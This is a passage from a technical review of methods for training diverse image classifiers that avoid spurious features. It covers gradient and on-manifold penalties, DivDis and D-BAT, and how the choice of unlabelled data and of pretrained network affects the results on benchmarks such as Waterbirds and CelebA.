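| 7 | 64.4 | +1.3 | +7.2 |
| 8 | 74.2 | +0.8 | +3.4 |
| 9 | 71.9 | +4.1 | +6.7 |
| 10 | 60.2 | +2.3 | +3.4 |

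The projection gives an average gain of 6.0 points, compared with 2.6 points for the independence loss alone. This is less than half the headline figure, but the projection beat the independence loss on every network, which is good evidence that it helps. The exact form of the constraint seems to matter little, since the other three versions averaged gains of 5.0 to 5.8 points.

The choice of pretrained network mattered more than the method. Network 10 reached 63.6% with hard projection, and eight of the other networks exceeded that with standard training.

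These gains are all for the best of 12 classifiers, selected by accuracy on the test images. The independence loss widened the range of accuracies in both directions, so a classifier picked at random could be less accurate than the standard one.

Accuracy on network 1 stopped improving at about 10 to 14 classifiers, and the estimated intrinsic dimension of the features was 12. This result supports the proposed limit better than the collage results do, because the team raised the number of principal components along with the number of classifiers. A fixed number of components therefore can't explain why the gains stopped.

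### Questions about photographs

GQA is a dataset of photographs with written questions about them. A companion dataset, GQA-OOD, separates questions whose correct answer is common for their type from those whose answer is rare. A model that gives the usual answer will do well on the first group and badly on the second.

Teney and colleagues first used only yes/no questions. They described each photograph by 2,048 frozen features, averaged over the objects in it, and applied the penalties to these features. With three models, the best accuracies in per cent were:

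| Training | Ordinary validation | Common answers | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67.9 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Independence loss | 67.6 | 70.5 | 67.1 |
| Both constraints | 68.7 | 71.9 | 72.5 |

The clearest gain is the six points on rare answers, but its size is uncertain. Sets of 4, 8, 12 and 16 models with both constraints reached 70.5%, 69.1%, 69.4% and 71.5%, respectively. Adding models shouldn't make the best one worse, so differences of a few points may be due to chance or tuning. All these sets still did better on rare answers than the standard sets of 3 and 16 models.

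The team also compared heatmaps of the image regions behind the models' answers. The average correlation between two models' heatmaps fell from 0.68 with standard training to 0.57 with the independence loss, and was 0.59 with the on-manifold constraint added. So on these questions the independence loss made the models rely on more varied regions, and the on-manifold constraint improved accuracy without increasing that variety.

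These gains did not appear on the full dataset, which includes all types of question. The best of three models improved by about one point on the ordinary validation questions, from 49.7% to 51.0% in one version and 50.7% in another. Its accuracy on rare answers fell from 35.6% to 35.2% and 33.8%. Teney and colleagues describe the accuracies as very similar to those of standard training. In one version, the heatmaps were also slightly more alike than with standard training. The team had kept the settings from the yes/no experiments and said it was still trying other settings and larger sets.

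### Why the backbone has to stay frozen

The models shared a frozen backbone on both real datasets. Teney and colleagues rule out training the backbone with the independence loss because of the copying problem mentioned earlier.

Suppose the backbone measures how blue a picture is and writes the same number $s$ into two channels, $h_1$ and $h_2$. One head computes $4h_1-2$ and another $4h_2-2$. Their gradients with respect to the channels are (4, 0) and (0, 4), which are perpendicular, so the independence loss is zero. But both heads compute $4s-2$, so the two models are identical, and both gradients with respect to the pixels are four times the gradient of $s$. Copying a feature is much easier than learning a new one, so training would probably produce this solution.

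An on-manifold constraint on the channels could in principle detect the copy. Since $h_1$ always equals $h_2$, the features lie on a line, and each head's gradient would have an on-manifold loss of 8. But the method estimates the manifold before training starts, so if the backbone changes during training, the estimate would have to be updated continually to match its features. Measuring the gradients at the pixels would also detect the copy, but the optimiser would have to differentiate gradients through the whole backbone at every step.

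The alternative is to train complete, separate networks. Teney and colleagues say that memory use grows in proportion to the number of models, while computing time grows more slowly because the models share each batch of images.

### Whether ordinary gradients follow the manifold

The extra penalty would be unnecessary if accurate classifiers already had gradients along the manifold. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured whether they do while studying when gradients explain a classifier's decisions well. They trained an auto-encoder on MNIST and used it to generate new 32-by-32-pixel digits, each from ten numbers, so the manifold of the new dataset was known exactly and had ten dimensions.

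A gradient's score is the length of its projection onto the tangent space divided by its full length. For a manifold of $k$ dimensions among $d$ pixels, a random vector scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is 0.1 here because $k=10$ and $d=1024$. The gradients of a classifier with over 99% test accuracy averaged 0.31. This is well above chance, but a gradient with that score still has about 90% of its squared length ($1-0.31^2$) in directions off the manifold. Adversarial training raised the average to 0.68.

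The alignment rose quickly at the start of training, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Enlarging the digits to 256 by 256 pixels also reduced the alignment, which suggests that it is worse for pictures of realistic size. Bordt and colleagues also proved that accuracy doesn't guarantee alignment by constructing a classifier that makes no errors on test data, but whose gradients lie in the tangent space for just under half of the pictures and are perpendicular to it for just under half.

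Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connect on-manifold gradients to robustness. If tiny random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel changes a picture, the average squared change in the score is $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$. If only the part of the noise that points off the manifold remains, the average is $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f_{\text{off}}\rVert^2$, where $\nabla f_{\text{off}}$ is the off-manifold part of the gradient. The ratio of the two is

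$$\frac{\lVert\nabla f_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}$$

which is the on-manifold loss divided by the squared length of the gradient. For (1, 0, 1) it is 0.5. A gradient that lies along the manifold therefore means the same thing as a score that doesn't respond to small unnatural changes.

This suggests a way to achieve part of the effect with less computation. Penalizing the length of the whole gradient also shortens its off-manifold part, which can shrink without raising the prediction loss. Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with such a penalty and with other methods that make models robust. As they strengthened the penalty, sensitivity to off-manifold changes fell at first while sensitivity to on-manifold changes stayed about the same. Beyond a certain strength, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

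Their result may help explain why the dot product did better than the squared cosine on the collages, since shortening the gradients reduces only the dot product. Combining the squared cosine with a penalty on gradient length would test this directly. When Teney and colleagues tried length penalties on the collages, they left out the independence loss.

Srinivas and colleagues also distinguish the signal, the part of a picture that carries information about the label, from the distractor, the part that doesn't. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier follow only the signal. The on-manifold loss doesn't separate the two, so two models can satisfy both penalties and still rely on the same predictive feature.

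In the three-pixel example, let $x_1$ be 1 for a bird and −1 otherwise, and let $x_2$ be the lighting, which varies between −0.5 and 0.5 regardless of the label. The scores $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ have the gradients (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). These are perpendicular and lie in the plane, so both penalties are zero. Both models classify every picture correctly, and only because of $x_1$. Bordt and colleagues similarly point out that, as an explanation, even a random direction in the tangent space looks structured but may be unrelated to the classifier's decision.

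### Better estimates of the manifold

Teney and colleagues expected that newer generative models, including diffusion models, would give better projections than their auto-encoders. A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise step by step. At each step, a network estimates the score, the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable. *TCFG* (2025) cites proofs that, close to the data, the score is almost perpendicular to the manifold, so it can be used to identify the directions that lead off the manifold.

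*GeoEdit* (2026) describes a way to turn a diffusion model into a projection. It makes many small random changes to the noise from which the model generates a picture, and runs the model on each version. PCA on the resulting pictures, which differ slightly from the original, gives the natural directions at that point. The projection is as simple as in ordinary PCA, but its directions vary from picture to picture, and the formula would fit directly into the on-manifold loss. However, the method was developed for editing images, and using it in training would require generating a batch of pictures for every training example.

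The diffusion model may not need to be very good for this purpose. *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives theory and experiments in which a coarsely trained model recovers the shape of the manifold well before it starts to memorise individual training images. That would help in fields such as medicine, where images can be scarce.

Work on explaining trained classifiers has come closest to this use. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) describes an earlier method called ACE, which looks for a realistic change to a picture that would alter the classifier's decision. ACE filters the classifier's gradients by adding noise and then removing it with a diffusion model, so that the picture doesn't change in the unnatural ways typical of adversarial examples.

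A more realistic generative model doesn't automatically give a more useful constraint. Bordt and colleagues note that the best auto-encoders of their time needed almost as many latent dimensions as the image has pixels. If the estimated manifold has as many dimensions as the pixel space, every gradient lies along it and the on-manifold loss is always zero. *GeoEdit* avoids this by keeping only the main directions, but someone still has to choose how many. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) raises the more basic objection that keeping changes on the manifold adds another model whose validity needs checking. Later work on diverse classifiers instead uses diffusion models to generate unlabelled images on which the classifiers learn to disagree.

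## Training models to disagree on unlabelled images

The outline model and the background model agree on every training picture, but for a bird on a pavement the outline model predicts "bird" and the background model predicts "no bird". A training term that compares the two models' predictions on such pictures can separate them without using their gradients or the correct labels. It also avoids much of the conflict with accuracy that limited earlier rewards for different predictions, because two models only have to agree on the kind of picture that both classify accurately. Two teams published methods based on this idea at about the same time in 2022.

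### Independent heads on a shared backbone

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call their method DivDis. One backbone feeds several heads, each of which is just a final layer, and all of them train together. Each training step uses a batch of labelled training pictures and a batch of unlabelled pictures, which should come from the conditions where the model will be used. Every head learns to predict the labels of the first batch. On the second batch, a penalty measures the mutual information between the predictions of each pair of heads:

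$$I(f_i,f_j)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of unlabelled pictures to which head $i$ gives label $a$ and head $j$ gives label $b$, while $p_i(a)$ and $p_j(b)$ are the shares for each head separately. (The program uses the heads' probabilities instead of hard labels, so that the optimiser has a gradient to follow.) Suppose two heads label 100 unlabelled pictures as follows:

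| | Head B: bird | Head B: no bird |
|---|---|---|
| Head A: bird | 40 | 10 |
| Head A: no bird | 10 | 40 |

Each head answers "bird" for half of the pictures, so if their answers were unrelated, each cell would have 25 pictures. The mutual information would then be zero, because knowing one head's answer would not help guess the other's. The actual mutual information is $0.8\ln(0.4/0.25)+0.2\ln(0.1/0.25)$, or about 0.19.

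A head could also bring the mutual information to zero by calling every unlabelled picture a bird. DivDis therefore has an optional third term, which compares the frequencies of a head's labels on the unlabelled pictures with assumed frequencies $p(y)$:

$$\sum_a p_i(a)\,\ln\frac{p_i(a)}{p(a)}$$

If the assumed frequencies are equal, a head that always predicts "bird" has a penalty of 0.69, while one that predicts "bird" for 60% of the pictures has a penalty of 0.02. Training minimises the prediction losses plus the other two terms, each with its own weight. Each step takes roughly twice the time and memory of a standard training step because the network processes two batches. Afterwards, a few labelled pictures from the new conditions (16 in most of the experiments) are enough to choose a head.

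### Networks that contradict earlier ones

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train complete, separate networks one after another. Their method is called D-BAT, for "diversity-by-disagreement training". The first network trains in the standard way. The second minimises its prediction loss on the training pictures plus $\alpha$ times a penalty on each unlabelled picture:

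$$-\ln\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)\,p_2\big)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two networks give to "bird". If the networks drew their answers at random with these probabilities, the expression in brackets would be the chance that the answers differ. For a bird on a pavement, suppose the first network relies on the background and gives "bird" a probability of 0.1, while the second gives it 0.8:

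| | Second: bird (0.8) | Second: no bird (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| First: bird (0.1) | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| First: no bird (0.9) | 0.72 | 0.18 |

The two cells in which the answers differ add up to 0.74, so the penalty is $-\ln 0.74$, or 0.30. If the second network also gave "bird" a probability of 0.1, the two cells would add up to 0.18 and the penalty would be 1.71. With more than two classes, the program treats the label that one of the networks predicts as one class and all the remaining labels as a second class.

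Pagliardini and colleagues derive the method from a worst-case argument. Assume that some labelling rule is correct for both the training pictures and the unlabelled ones. Nobody knows this rule, but it is one of the rules that fit the training data. The first network's error on the unlabelled pictures therefore can't exceed its disagreement with whichever of those rules contradicts it most:

$$\text{error of } h_1\ \le\ \max_{h_2\text{ fits the training data}}\ \text{disagreement}(h_1,h_2)$$

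D-BAT trains a second network to fit the same labelled images as the first but disagree with it on unlabelled images. If this succeeds, either network could be right, so the first might be wrong on every unlabelled image where they disagree.

Training both networks at once was unstable. On a small two-dimensional task, the resulting models were relatively simple but more complex than those from sequential training, and they did not include the simplest model. Pagliardini and colleagues wanted to keep that model because the simple feature may be the right one. With the gradient penalty on the collages, however, sequential training never learned features beyond the digit tile.

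### The inverted copy

Two models can disagree on every unlabelled image and still use the same feature. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model and its "adversary", which returns the opposite answer on every unlabelled image but depends on exactly the same input.

The table compares three possible second models, assuming that the first model relies on the background and that the unlabelled pictures contain the four combinations of outline and background in equal numbers. The mutual information is calculated for definite answers, and the D-BAT penalty for models that are 99% sure of every answer.

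| Second model | Share of pictures with different answers | Mutual information | Average D-BAT penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0% | 0.69 | 3.92 |
| Outline model | 50% | 0 | 1.97 |
| Inverted copy | 100% | 0.69 | 0.02 |

Mutual information is as high for the inverted copy as for the exact copy, because in both cases one model's answer determines the other's. It is lowest for the outline model. The D-BAT penalty is lowest for the inverted copy.

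The inverted copy must still classify the training pictures correctly, so it has to recognise the unlabelled pictures and reverse the first model's answers only on those. If the unlabelled pictures all had a slight yellow tint, a network could learn to associate sky with birds in normal pictures and with the absence of birds in tinted ones. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails to produce different features when telling the two sets of pictures apart is easier than learning another feature. This also limits the worst-case argument. If the two sets don't overlap and the network can represent any rule, some rule fits the training data and contradicts the first network everywhere else, so the bound is always 100%. D-BAT gives a useful second model only if training finds a way to disagree that is simpler than recognising the unlabelled pictures.

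Mutual information fails on a different set of unlabelled pictures. Suppose only the two mismatched combinations occur, birds away from the sky and sky without birds. The outline model and the background model then disagree on every picture, and their mutual information rises from 0 to 0.69, the same value as if one model were a copy of the other. The D-BAT penalty is lowest for this pair. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, for a task of this form, if the first model uses only one feature, the second model that minimises the D-BAT loss uses only the other.

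### Points in two dimensions

Both teams used a small task in which the labelled points fill two opposite quarters of a square, with one class at the upper left and the other at the lower right. A vertical, horizontal or diagonal boundary can each separate the classes perfectly, and standard training finds the diagonal one.

In the version by Lee and colleagues, the unlabelled points cover the whole square and the vertical boundary is correct. The two heads of DivDis first learned nearly the same boundary. After about 100 steps, their boundaries moved apart until each head relied on a different coordinate, and one head became much more accurate on the unlabelled points than the standard model. When Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads, the heads' boundaries covered the whole range that fits the labelled points, including the diagonal. DivDis also found both the vertical and horizontal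 boundaries after Lee and colleagues added noise that made the vertical one harder to learn.

Pagliardini and colleagues use the same task to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure. They placed unlabelled points only in the two empty quarters, fixed the first boundary as horizontal and looked for the best second boundary under each measure. Maximising disagreement gave the vertical boundary, but minimising mutual information gave the diagonal.

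The two results differ because the unlabelled points differ. Pagliardini and colleagues used points in the two empty quarters, where the vertical boundary disagrees with the horizontal one on every point. The diagonal agrees with the horizontal on half of the points in each quarter, so it counts as independent. DivDis's own experiment used points from the whole square, where the horizontal and vertical boundaries agree on half of the points and their mutual information is zero. The diagonal agrees with the horizontal on three quarters of those points, and their mutual information is 0.13. The objection is therefore correct for the points Pagliardini and colleagues used, but it doesn't apply to DivDis's experiment.

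### When the simple feature predicts every training label

On pictures, the hardest test is one in which the spurious feature matches the label in every training example. Pagliardini and colleagues built three datasets of this kind. In Colored MNIST, each of the ten digits has its own colour. The other two join a handwritten zero or one to a picture of clothing or a vehicle, as Shah and colleagues had done. In the test pictures, the simple feature is random. The table gives the test accuracy of the better of two networks when the unlabelled pictures came from the test conditions:

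| Dataset | Simple feature | Feature needed at test time | Standard training (%) | D-BAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Colour | Shape of the digit | 12.3 | 90.2 |
| Digits and clothes | Digit | Coat or dress | 52.9 | 94.8 |
| Digits and vehicles | Digit | Car or truck | 50.0 | 73.3 |

Standard training scored close to chance on all three, which is 10% for the ten digits and 50% for the other two. The second D-BAT network must have learned the complex feature, since the simple one is useless on these test pictures. Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on digits and vehicles. Its better head reached over 75%, compared with 50% for standard training. Heatmaps gave direct evidence that the heads relied on different features, with one using the digit and the other the vehicle.

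The unlabelled images in these experiments made the task easier because they contained the two features in every combination. Both methods can do much worse with less suitable images.

### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of water or land. In 95% of the training pictures, waterbirds are on water and landbirds are on land. A classifier that uses only the background would label 95% of these pictures correctly but mislabel every waterbird on land.

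Worst-group accuracy reveals this failure. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds form four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of them. The background classifier scores 0%, however rare the mismatched pictures are. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires test pictures labelled with both the bird and the background.

When settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy, which requires background labels, DivDis reached 85.6% on this measure. JTT, a method that trains a second model with more weight on the first model's mistakes, reached 86.7%. When Lee and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, DivDis fell to 81.0% and JTT to 62.5%. DivDis did less well on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, reaching 55.0% with either way of choosing settings. JTT reached 81.1% there when settings were chosen with group labels and 40.6% when they were chosen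 without them.

They then removed all the mismatched pictures from the training data, so that the spurious feature predicted every label. For CelebA they used four pairs of attributes. The worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Dataset and label | Spurious feature | Standard training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: kind of bird | Background | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA: mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
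| CelebA: attractive | Smiling | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| CelebA: wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| CelebA: heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |

Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, but as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, it can't do much here because the training data no longer contain the groups that need more weight. DivDis also had unlabelled pictures of the missing groups and 16 labels from the test conditions for choosing a head. The differences in the table therefore reflect this extra information more than the quality of the algorithms. The extra information didn't always help, since DivDis did worse than standard training on wavy hair. Without the term for label frequencies, DivDis's accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.5%, so most of the improvement came from the mutual information term.

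D-BAT raised accuracy on the original Waterbirds from 86.0% to 88.7%. These percentages are ordinary test accuracy, so they can't be compared with the figures above. On Office-Home, which has images of 65 kinds of everyday objects, Pagliardini and colleagues trained on product pictures and clip art and tested on photographs. The better of two D-BAT networks reached 51.1%, compared with 50.4% for standard training, but this difference is within the variation between runs.

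### Chest X-rays and tumours

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a thin tube called a chest drain. Many of the X-rays labelled as pneumothorax in the CXR-14 collection show a chest drain. A classifier that detects drains will do well on these X-rays, but it will miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

Lee and colleagues trained DivDis with two heads and measured AUC separately for patients with and without a drain. For patients without a drain, AUC was 0.717 with standard training and 0.737 with DivDis. For patients with a drain, it was 0.904 and 0.902. They also tried pseudo-labelling, in which a network learns from its own predictions on the unlabelled images, to check whether those images alone explained the gain. Pseudo-labelling reached 0.721 for patients without a drain, so most of the gain seems to come from making the heads differ.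 But the gain is small, and the chosen head was still much better at recognising a pneumothorax when a drain was present.

The unlabelled X-rays also involved some hidden labelling, because the team sampled them so that half showed a drain and half didn't. This is only possible if someone knows which pictures contain drains, and a hospital that knew this could also use the information in other ways.

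The gains were larger on Camelyon17, the tumour images from several hospitals. D-BAT raised accuracy at the test hospital from 80.3% to 93.1% when it used unlabelled images from that hospital, and to 88.8% when it used unlabelled images from the validation hospital. DivDis, which also used unlabelled validation images, reached 90.4%.

Lee and colleagues compare their figure with the 82.5% that Teney and colleagues got from gradient and manifold constraints. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Teney and colleagues trained only linear classifiers on the frozen features of a network that scored 68.4% with standard training, whereas D-BAT's baseline, a complete ResNet-50, already scored 80.3%. On the other hand, Teney and colleagues picked their best classifier by its accuracy on the test images, while Pagliardini and colleagues used the labelled validation images.

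D-BAT's gain of 12.8 points on this dataset is also hard to explain. The best value of $\alpha$ was $10^{-6}$, the smallest of the six that Pagliardini and colleagues tried. The derivative of the penalty with respect to the second network's score for a picture is at most 1, so at this weight an unlabelled picture changes the network at most about a millionth as strongly as a badly misclassified training picture. Such a weak penalty could matter once the network fits its training pictures almost perfectly. Pagliardini and colleagues explain that a strong penalty would do harm here because contradicting the first network produces errors if that network is already mostly right about the new hospital, but this doesn't explain how such a weak penalty could help so much.

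### More than two features

DivDis and D-BAT can train more than two models, although Teney and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they learn only two and so wouldn't do well on the collages, which have four predictive tiles. Lee and colleagues later ran DivDis on the collages with four heads, using unlabelled collages in which the tiles varied independently. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the best model for each tile. Lee and colleagues also ran the gradient penalty, using the 2021 version, which has no manifold constraint.

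| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| Gradient penalty, 16 separate networks | 99.7 | 86.3 | 65.9 | 60.8 |
| Gradient penalty, 16 networks sharing weights | 99.7 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| DivDis, 4 heads, larger collages | 96.5 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 52.7 |
| Gradient penalty, 16 separate networks, larger collages | 99.8 | 49.6 | 52.0 | 49.7 |

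DivDis made good use of three tiles with only four heads, but it hardly learned the vehicles. At the original size, the separate networks did much better on the house numbers and the vehicles and about as well on the other two tiles, but they had about 15 times as many weights. On collages of 32 by 32 pixels, the gradient penalty found nothing except the digit, while DivDis did about as well as before. A picture with four times as many pixels offers more ways for gradients to be perpendicular, but it doesn't change how many answers two heads have in common. (Teney and colleagues' own results on larger collages were much better, but they had added the manifold constraint and used features from a frozen ResNet.)

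Mutual information suits larger sets of models better than disagreement. If four models each use a different tile, every pair has zero mutual information. But when there are only two labels, a third model can't disagree with both of two models that already disagree with each other. If the first two are 99% sure of opposite answers, the third model's two D-BAT penalties add up to 3.94 when it is also 99% sure of either answer, but to 1.39 when it gives each label a probability of one half. The D-BAT penalty therefore pushes the third model towards uncertainty rather than a new feature. D-BAT ensembles of up to five networks were still more accurate than ordinary ensembles on Waterbirds, but accuracy doesn't show how many features the networks used.

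Training for disagreement works better than the 2021 gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues when there are only two models. Pagliardini and colleagues tested the penalty with two heads on pictures that joined a zero or one to a seven or nine. Neither head learned the second digit well, and stronger penalties lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures. D-BAT's second network used the second digit without losing accuracy. Pagliardini and colleagues note that the gradient penalty might have needed more heads, since Teney and colleagues used up to 96.

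### What each family needs and what it shows

The gradient penalty alone needs only labelled images. The manifold constraint also needs unlabelled ones, but only to estimate which changes are natural, whereas DivDis and D-BAT train models to disagree on them. Pagliardini and colleagues tried to do without unlabelled data on their two-dimensional task by searching near each training point for a point where the models disagreed. They report that this doesn't work for images, because a tiny change to the pixels is usually enough to make two deep networks disagree.

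Comparing predictions allows the backbone to train along with the heads. Copying one feature into several channels can defeat a gradient penalty, but it doesn't lower the mutual information between heads, because heads that read different copies still make identical predictions. DivDis can therefore share almost all of its weights between heads and still learn features that a frozen backbone might lack.

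Neither kind of penalty guarantees that two models use different features. Suppose blueness is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the unlabelled pictures, while the training pictures of birds have values between 0.5 and 0.75 and the other training pictures have values below 0.25. One model answers "bird" when blueness is above 0.5, and another answers "bird" when it is between 0.25 and 0.75. Both classify every training picture correctly. On the unlabelled pictures, each combination of answers occurs a quarter of the time, so the mutual information between the models' answers is zero, although both models use only blueness.

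The model with two thresholds is more complex, so simplicity bias should make training less likely to find it whenever another simple feature is available. DivDis and D-BAT therefore depend on the bias they are meant to overcome. Their penalties rule out the first model's solution, and simplicity bias then largely determines which of the remaining solutions training finds. The collages and the two-part pictures can show whether that solution uses a new feature, because their test sets vary each feature separately. Higher accuracy at a new hospital doesn't show this, since a model might also achieve it by using the same features better.

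## How the choice of unlabelled images decides the result

DivDis and D-BAT can return different models from the same training images when only the unlabelled images change. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied how often the spurious feature agreed with the correct label in the unlabelled set, and they also varied the network. Either change could make a method fail where it had previously worked well.

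### Two features and three mixtures

In the bird example, call a picture matched if the outline and the background point to the same label, and mismatched if they don't. All the training pictures are matched. Suppose one model relies on the background and the other on the outline, and the two labels are equally common. The penalties for this pair then depend only on the share of mismatched pictures in the unlabelled set. (As before, the mutual information is for definite answers and the D-BAT penalty for models that are 99% sure.)

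| Mismatched pictures | Mutual information | Average D-BAT penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.97 |

DivDis penalises mutual information, so its penalty for the background and outline models is lowest when half of the unlabelled pictures are mismatched, while D-BAT's is lowest when all of them are. An inverted copy of the background model has a D-BAT penalty of 0.02 in every mixture, so adding matched pictures makes D-BAT's penalty higher for the outline model than for the inverted copy.

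The training loss works against the inverted copy, because matched unlabelled pictures look like training pictures. Suppose the second network can't tell them apart, and the first is certain and correct on both. Let $r$ be the share of matched pictures in the unlabelled set, $\alpha$ the weight of the penalty and $p$ the probability that the second network gives to the correct label of a matched picture. The part of the loss that depends on $p$ is

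$$-\ln p-\alpha r\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p=1/(1+\alpha r)$. If half of the unlabelled pictures are matched, $p$ is 0.67 at $\alpha=1$ but only 0.29 at $\alpha=5$. With the larger weight, the second network would mislabel the training pictures.

Benoit and colleagues worked out the solutions for the earlier task with points in a square. They assumed that the first boundary was horizontal and the correct one vertical. To compare the two penalties fairly, they used a version of DivDis that trains its models one after another, as D-BAT does.

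When every unlabelled point was mismatched, D-BAT again found the vertical boundary and DivDis found the diagonal one, which labelled 75% of the whole square correctly. When 75% of the unlabelled points were mismatched, DivDis's boundary steepened from 45 to 56 degrees above the horizontal and labelled 83% of the square correctly. When 50% were mismatched, DivDis found the vertical boundary, while D-BAT found the horizontal one with its labels reversed, so it got every training point wrong.

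### The same test on pictures

The pattern also appeared on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a vehicle or a piece of clothing. D-BAT did best when all the unlabelled pictures were mismatched, and DivDis did best when half were. Other proportions lowered accuracy by up to 30 points. With no mismatched pictures, neither method can do better than chance, because the two features always predict the same label.

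These experiments used large weights, 5 for D-BAT and 50 for DivDis. By the calculation above, a smaller weight might have helped D-BAT, and Pagliardini and colleagues had reached 73.3% accuracy on digits and vehicles with half of the unlabelled images mismatched. But when Benoit and colleagues tried several weights, larger ones generally gave better accuracy, and the pattern remained even with the best weight for each mixture.

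The effect was much smaller on celebrity photographs, where the label was hair colour and the spurious feature was gender. These are average test accuracies in per cent:

| Mismatched pictures | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| 50% | 82.8 | 86.1 |
| 0% | 74.6 | 73.2 |

Each method again did best at its own mixture, but by only 1.8 and 1.3 points. Including some mismatched images mattered far more here than getting their share right.

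### Why disagreement needs help from the network

Pagliardini and colleagues wanted D-BAT's models to spread out over all the solutions that fit the training data, so that one of them would lie close to the right one. Benoit and colleagues prove that models can spread out and still all be useless. Take four unlabelled pictures, and write 1 where a model is right and 0 where it is wrong. Seven models could have these results:

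0000, 1100, 0011, 1010, 0101, 1001, 0110

Any two of the models disagree on at least half of the pictures, and none gets more than half right. Benoit and colleagues use an error-correcting code to extend this to larger sets, with $2N-1$ such models for $N$ pictures when $N$ is any power of two. A flexible enough network could represent all of them while fitting the training data perfectly.

Real networks favour some of these labellings over others. Benoit and colleagues trained two new networks, from different starting weights, on the labels that a D-BAT or DivDis model gave to a set of pictures, and measured how often the new networks agreed on further pictures. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, they agreed on 82% of those pictures after training on D-BAT's labels and 81% after training on DivDis's, compared with 83% for the correct labels and 63% when the labels outside the training set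 were random. The two methods had therefore found regular patterns that networks learn easily, but these were the wrong patterns, since the D-BAT model labelled only 60.1% of the test pictures correctly and the DivDis model only 57.3%.

What a network learns easily depends on its design and its pretraining (earlier training on other pictures). Benoit and colleagues compared ten combinations of the two. Five appear below, including a vision transformer (ViT), which processes a picture as a sequence of small patches. The figures, in per cent, are ordinary accuracy on Office-Home and worst-group accuracy on the version of Waterbirds without mismatched training pictures.

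| Network and pretraining | Office-Home: standard | Office-Home: D-BAT | Office-Home: DivDis | Waterbirds: standard | Waterbirds: D-BAT | Waterbirds: DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet with labels | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| ViT, ImageNet with labels | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 |
| ViT, filling in hidden patches (MAE) | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 |
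| ViT, matching views of a picture (DINO) | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 |

On Office-Home, replacing the pretrained ResNet-50 with the ViT trained on ImageNet labels raised accuracy with standard training by 17.6 points. Adding D-BAT to that ViT raised accuracy by another 3.3 points, while adding DivDis instead lowered it. The disagreement penalties helped much more on Waterbirds, where they more than doubled the pretrained ResNet-50's accuracy. But on Waterbirds, the ViT that was best on Office-Home did worse with DivDis than with standard training.

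Accuracy on ImageNet was no guide to the choice either, because the network that scored highest there, the ViT with hidden patches, was never the best on these tasks. (Lee and colleagues had reported 82.4% for DivDis on a version of this Waterbirds task. For a fair comparison with D-BAT, Benoit and colleagues used another copy of the dataset and switched off the random alterations that DivDis normally makes to its training pictures.)

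Training more models didn't compensate for a poor choice of network. With the ViT pretrained on ImageNet labels, D-BAT's second model reached 57.2% on Waterbirds, and none of the next three exceeded 45.5%. With a weaker ResNet-50, the best DivDis head reached 49.4% in a set of two and 48.4% in a set of five. Larger DivDis sets, of up to 64 heads, made the best head worse. Benoit and colleagues suspect that the penalty becomes hard to optimise when averaged over so many pairs of heads.

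A third model may have few new features to learn on Waterbirds, where the test separates only two. On the collages, which have four, the gradient penalty did work better with more models. Still, adding models did not help on Waterbirds, although it should have if no model uses the bird feature well.

The best network also depends on the unlabelled images. Benoit and colleagues showed this with D-BAT and two artificial labellings of CIFAR-10. The training set contained only images on which both labellings agreed with the correct labels. A plain network without convolutions learned one labelling most readily, and ResNet-18 most readily learned the other.

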